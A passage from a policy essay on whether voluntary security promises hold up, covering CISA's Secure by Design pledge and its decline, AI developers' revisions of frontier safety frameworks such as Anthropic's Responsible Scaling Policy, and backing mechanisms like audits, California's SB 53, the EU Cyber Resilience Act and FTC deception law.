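But this works only if someone checks. The hospital has to know about the pledge, work out when the company signed, and notice that the company is missing from the progress page. Some companies that did report are missing from that page too, so the hospital then has to search the company's own website. If it finds nothing there, the company may have explained its difficulties privately to CISA, as the pledge allows. Few buyers will do all this for every supplier, and meanwhile the company can keep telling them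 it has signed.

CISA could have made it much easier for buyers to see which signatories had not reported, without judging any company. Beside each name on its list of signatories, it could have put the date when the company's year under the pledge ended and either a link to its report or the words "no report received".

A large buyer can also copy the pledge's goals into its contracts. If a supplier's contract with a hospital requires it to turn on MFA by default by June and it misses the deadline, the hospital can withhold payment in July. A small clinic rarely has that much bargaining power. Federal buyers can't rely on the progress page to vet suppliers, since CISA warns there that a listing doesn't mean a company has met the minimum security standards for any federal contract.

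### The charge that the pledge has no teeth

Weeks after the pledge launched, some critics expected little from it. In ReversingLabs' *Will CISA's Secure by Design pledge be a catalyst for better software*, David Lindner of Contrast Security, a software security company, called it "a PR stunt", although he supported the practices it promotes. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, said it suited both sides, because companies could market themselves alongside CISA and CISA could spread its message about passwords and patches.

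CISA's August 2026 review of exploited flaws gave the critics some support. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws involve "stubborn weaknesses", types of mistake that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. The article adds that CISA didn't address why years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered".

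The 41.5% figure is weak evidence about the pledge. The catalogue covers companies that never signed, and attackers often exploit products that are years old. A signatory that stopped writing SQL injection flaws in June 2024 could still have old ones in the catalogue in 2025. The figure does show that the problem the pledge was meant to reduce is still large.

Signatories argue that companies will attempt things under a voluntary pledge that they would never accept as a legal duty. CyberScoop's *Industry leaders on CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* reports that all four witnesses at a House hearing in December 2024 called the pledge a net positive. Two of them worked for signatories, Google and Fortinet. Fortinet's Jim Richberg, who had helped draft the pledge, said the goal on vulnerability classes was "the stretch goal" even for companies of that size. Google's Heather Adkins said the goal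 is hard partly because Google's products include open-source code whose development the company doesn't control.

A good argument against fining a company that tries to eliminate a vulnerability class and fails is that companies would have insisted on an easier goal if they could be fined for missing it. But that argument doesn't apply to every goal in the pledge. Publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy doesn't depend on anyone else's code, so a company that hasn't done it after a year can't blame the difficulty of the engineering.

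Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, another witness, wanted Congress or CISA to offer incentives. He also wanted the programme to include makers of operational technology, the equipment that runs factories and water plants, and he suggested support for safety-certified tools for memory-safe languages. Incentives would avoid the hostility that penalties cause, but companies' claims would still need checking. If the government gave companies a tax credit for eliminating default passwords, someone would first have to confirm that the passwords were gone.

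Timothy Chick of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute thinks a pledge can work because people and organisations that state a goal in public are more likely to reach it, and others then join them. If the pledge failed, he told ReversingLabs, the government should change the legal protection that software makers already have rather than enforce Secure by Design practices directly.

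Chick would let makers keep some contractual limits on their liability only if they follow recognised best practices. Suppose an attacker uses an SQL injection flaw to copy every salary from the payroll service, and its customers lose $5 million. The contract limits the company's liability to one year's fees, or $50,000. Under Chick's proposal, that limit would hold if the company had used parametrised queries throughout. Otherwise, the customers could sue for the full $5 million.

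The proposal has an advantage over inspection, since officials would not have to visit thousands of software makers. Each company would have a reason to check its own code, and a court would examine the code only after someone had suffered a loss. However, customers would have to discover the break-in, trace it to the flaw and afford a lawsuit. Someone would also have to decide which practices count as recognised. The proposal would move enforcement from an agency to the courts, although Chick presents it as an alternative to enforcement, and lawmakers would still have to change the law.

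In 2023, it seemed possible that software makers would become legally liable for flaws in their products. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that people saw CISA's voluntary guidelines as a step towards the Biden administration's plan to impose this liability. A company that expected such a law had a reason to cooperate early. The pledge may therefore have put some pressure on companies in its first months, though only Congress, not CISA, could pass the law.

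### What became of the pledge inside CISA

The industry had resisted pressure from the start. TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025), a reprinted Cybersecurity Dive report, says the original plan for the pledge had firmer commitments, which executives opposed. Some companies complained that CISA was trying to regulate software security by other means. In March 2025, after the change of administration, the Business Software Alliance, a large trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity. The request didn't name Secure by Design, but the phrase matches the companies' earlier complaint.

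The three people who ran the programme and had been asking companies for reports left at about the same time. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Lord and Zabierek announced their resignations on 21 April 2025. They would no longer have been running the programme when the first signatories' one-year reports were due on 8 May.

CISA was shrinking. By late May 2025, most of its senior leaders had left or were about to leave, in at least the third round of reductions that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Most of CISA’s senior leaders are leaving the agency* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) cites a Nextgov estimate that the cuts have affected about a third of the staff.

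The turmoil nearly disrupted the CVE records, which are among the best evidence outsiders have about signatories. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that a leaked memo in April 2025 indicated that CISA would stop supporting the CVE programme. The agency reversed course within hours and extended the contract by about 11 months. If the programme had closed, nobody could have checked the pledge's CVE goal in the usual way.

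The stricter second-year requirements Cable had mentioned never appeared, which isn't surprising in these conditions. One person familiar with the project predicted that companies would "clap back" if CISA promoted the pledge again.

CISA still urges software makers to adopt Secure by Design. In its August 2026 review, it asked them to eliminate common vulnerability classes and publish roadmaps for the rest, which is close to the pledge's existing goals. On 26 October, it released a four-year strategy, *CISA 2030*. On software security, the agency plans to develop "data-driven guidance and best practices" with its partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that acting director Nick Andersen called on vendors and technology manufacturers,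 among others, "to act now".

Companies don't sign guidance, so it commits them to less than a pledge does. A customer can show that a signatory promised to increase the use of multi-factor authentication, but has no such promise to cite when a company doesn't follow a guidance document.

The pledge's future may depend on a review of CISA's services, which the agency said it would begin within 60 days, by Christmas 2026. It also promised a plan for carrying out its new strategy within 180 days, by late April 2027. Nextgov noted that CISA hasn't said which services will receive fewer resources. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "still recovering from major workforce cuts", so a programme that needs staff to read hundreds of company reports would be easy to drop.

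Zabierek and Lord have continued the work at the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit they launched on 9 November 2026. It aims to measure the state of software security, change the incentives behind it and raise what the public expects of software makers. In one of its first projects, the institute helped answer a government request for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database. Zabierek and Lord say that the database's main problem is a lack of accountability for the quality of records when they are created, and that software makers should be responsible for that quality. This would make part of the pledge's CVE goal closer to a duty.

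The institute could also become the independent reviewer that Cable wanted. Its founders know the pledge well, and measuring software security is one of their stated aims. But they haven't announced a plan to check signatories, and they are still asking for donations. They would be judging a programme they led, which is the conflict Cable wanted CISA to avoid. The institute is also seeking partners that build software, as well as ones that buy or study it, so it would need to explain how it would grade a partner.

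### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

A company that expects to miss a promise can also change it. The most prominent example so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it published a third version of the policy without that commitment.

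Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
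2. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, and this mostly didn't happen.
3. The company may be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

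These reasons all relate to competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the company's view, a pause would let less careful developers take the lead and would leave Anthropic unable to do useful safety research.

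The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. A separate list contains its recommendations for the whole industry, including stronger security for model weights that it had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and towards which it will grade its own progress.

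In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund consider three choices Anthropic had if it couldn't meet its old requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could use an escape clause, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that wasn't true. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund think the last choice was best, because an honest account of a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep.

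They also had several concerns. A Risk Report that finds serious danger will attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a believable signal because it was costly. Companies that copied Anthropic's first policy may now copy the retreat without copying the new reports. And Anthropic will mostly be reviewing its own work, because an outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text.

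Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how broadly the promise is read. On a narrow reading, it did not. The old policy contained the escape clause, and the company had always said it would revise the policy. Anthropic also made the change before it reached the higher levels, so there is no known case in which the policy required a pause and the company refused.

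A promise to pause is valuable mainly because the company will want to break it when it's time to pause. Suppose a chemical plant promises to shut down if pollution in a river reaches 10 units. At 9 units, the owner announces that the limit is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The owner has kept their word, and may be right that a plant upstream causes most of the pollution. But people who bought houses by the river because of the promise have still lost the protection they relied on.

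Anthropic also promised at Seoul to abandon any model that no safeguard could make acceptable, and a critic could reasonably ask how it can keep that promise under a framework without a pause commitment. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds, but no one is responsible for settling the disagreement.

Anthropic also doesn't explain why its new policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old one listed as an ability under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no reason in the policy, though they suggest that the company may no longer think such risks are likely to be catastrophic. In the same year, Anthropic's own model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, so readers could fairly expect a brief explanation.

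Part of Anthropic's account supports firm promises. The company says its old policy led it to build better filters against dangerous requests, because staff had to treat the filters as a condition of launching a model. It now hopes public goals will motivate staff equally well. They might, but a manager who misses a goal can still launch the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promise in a particular month must first find out which version applied. The company publishes a dated changelog that helps with this.

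### Rewrites without an explanation

Anthropic at least told readers what it had changed and why. xAI and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks in 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. The researchers found no clear justification for several changes that weakened the text.

| Developer | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | May give outside testers fuller versions of its publications |
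| xAI | Telling the police about a threat | Would do so immediately | "may notify" them |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Updating the safety case | Will update it | May update it "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

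Each change is small, but together they make the frameworks much harder to check. Under Google DeepMind's old wording, an outsider could have argued that its models had reached the threshold if AI research became 2.2 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024. The company can now choose a different period for comparison.

Some of the changes may be justified. A company might have learned that a threshold was badly designed, or simplified its public text while making its internal rules stricter. xAI could also point out that its February 2025 framework wasn't final. But readers can't tell whether a company has corrected a commitment or weakened it unless the company explains the change. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers publish a log of changes with the reasons for each.

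Some frameworks can become weaker without being rewritten, because they measure danger against what competitors have released. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Suppose another company releases a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and a month later Meta finishes one with the same ability. On a literal reading, Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold because it isn't unique, although a second source of the instructions may well make an attack more likely. The later version of Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to justify a release by comparing its model's added risk with that of competitors' models.

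### What can stand behind a promise

Publicity is the only consequence that CISA's pledge and the 2023 and 2024 AI commitments share. Governments and companies have started to add other consequences, which differ in what can be checked and in what a company risks by failing.

| Backing | Example | What it can check | What a failing company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | CISA's progress page | Whatever the company publishes | Embarrassment, if someone notices |
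| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises of September 2026 | Models and safeguards before release, within the access the company grants | A critical report, if the evaluators can publish one |
| Audits | Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company followed its procedures, and sometimes whether they work | Findings it has to answer |
| Fines for breaking a framework | California SB 53 | Promises specific enough to break | Up to $1 million for each violation |
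| Product law | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act | The product itself | Fines, or removal from the market |
| Deception law | The US Federal Trade Commission | Whether public claims were true | Usually an order first, and fines for breaking it |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them and OpenAI said it would do the same. They can notice a problem before the company releases a model, which a journalist reading the finished safety report can't. But they depend on the company for access, as the complaints about OpenAI's arrangement show. A company that dislikes their findings can narrow their access the following year unless a contract or a law prevents it.

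Illinois' approach is attractive because audits depend less on a company's goodwill when a law requires them. What an auditor can find depends on the audit's scope. Stelling and colleagues found that the version of Anthropic's framework they graded provided for a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that brief could confirm that the company had tested a model for biological risks before release, but couldn't object that the test was too easy. G42 promised both a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework and consultation with outside experts about its tests and safeguards. That combination is better, provided the experts' views reach the people who decide on releases.

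California's SB 53 makes a developer's own framework partly enforceable. Large frontier developers must publish one, and the state can fine them for not following it. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is easy to test whether a company kept a promise to notify the police immediately, but a company that says it "may notify" them complies whether or not it does.

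SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026, after xAI and Google DeepMind had made the changes in the table above. They would have to explain similar changes now. A poor explanation might satisfy the law, but critics could at least respond to it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal requirements instead of relying on companies' promises. Most of these requirements start in December 2027 and apply to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

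The act therefore covers the water-plant equipment that CISA's pledge leaves out, and a company can't avoid it by declining to sign anything. But it generally doesn't cover a stand-alone cloud service such as the payroll company's. Its ban on known flaws does little by itself about hidden defects, although the act also requires makers to test their products regularly, which makes them more likely to find those defects.

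Deception law, the oldest of these tools, lets the Federal Trade Commission act against a company that misleads its customers, even if the company had no duty to make the claim. If the payroll company advertised that it had "eliminated SQL injection" when it had only published a plan to do so, the commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive. Its case would be much weaker if the company had said only that it was making a good-faith effort towards the pledge's goals. For a first offence of this kind, the commission normally obtains an order and can seek fines only if the company later breaks it.

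Deception law and SB 53 both work best against a company that said something definite, so a company can protect itself by saying less.

### Whether fines lead companies to promise less

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test its safeguards before every release. It releases ten models in a year and, to meet deadlines, skips the outside test for two of them. Under SB 53, it could owe up to $2 million. A second developer writes that it "may invite" outside testers, and invites none. The second developer owes nothing because it hasn't broken its framework, even though it did less outside testing than the first.

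The first developer's lawyers will probably suggest using the second developer's wording next year. A developer with $12 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in under an hour, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade it to delay a major release. But changing the wording costs even less than the fine and removes the risk of a public finding that the company broke the law.

There isn't yet good evidence that the threat of fines has led companies to promise less. xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes before SB 53 took effect, though they may have had the bill in mind, since California's legislature was already considering it. Anthropic attributed its rewrite to competition, unclear thresholds and slow governments, not to fines. Software executives fought for weaker commitments in CISA's pledge even though nobody had proposed fining them for missing one, so companies evidently have other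 reasons to promise less.

Anthropic meets its obligations under laws such as SB 53 partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This separation may be sensible, because a company can set itself difficult goals in a voluntary policy without its lawyers removing them. But the promises a state can enforce may then be in a different document from the ones the company advertises, so it helps to check which document a quotation comes from.

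A promise that is expensive to keep can also distort what a company reports. Williams and Freund note that, under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company therefore had a reason not to declare it. A fine for continuing past a threshold would strengthen that reason. If a test result is borderline, a developer can avoid both the safeguards and the fine by deciding that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

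Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by setting a minimum. If every large developer must have outsiders test its safeguards before release, the second developer can't avoid testing by saying only that it "may" do it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly does this, since the frameworks its signatories submit must meet specified criteria. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further, because software makers have the same duties no matter how little they have promised.

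A minimum standard doesn't solve the problem of borderline results, because the company would still interpret its own tests. Someone else has to see the results before release and be free to disagree publicly. An evaluator inside the company could do this, but only if the company can't remove her for disagreeing.
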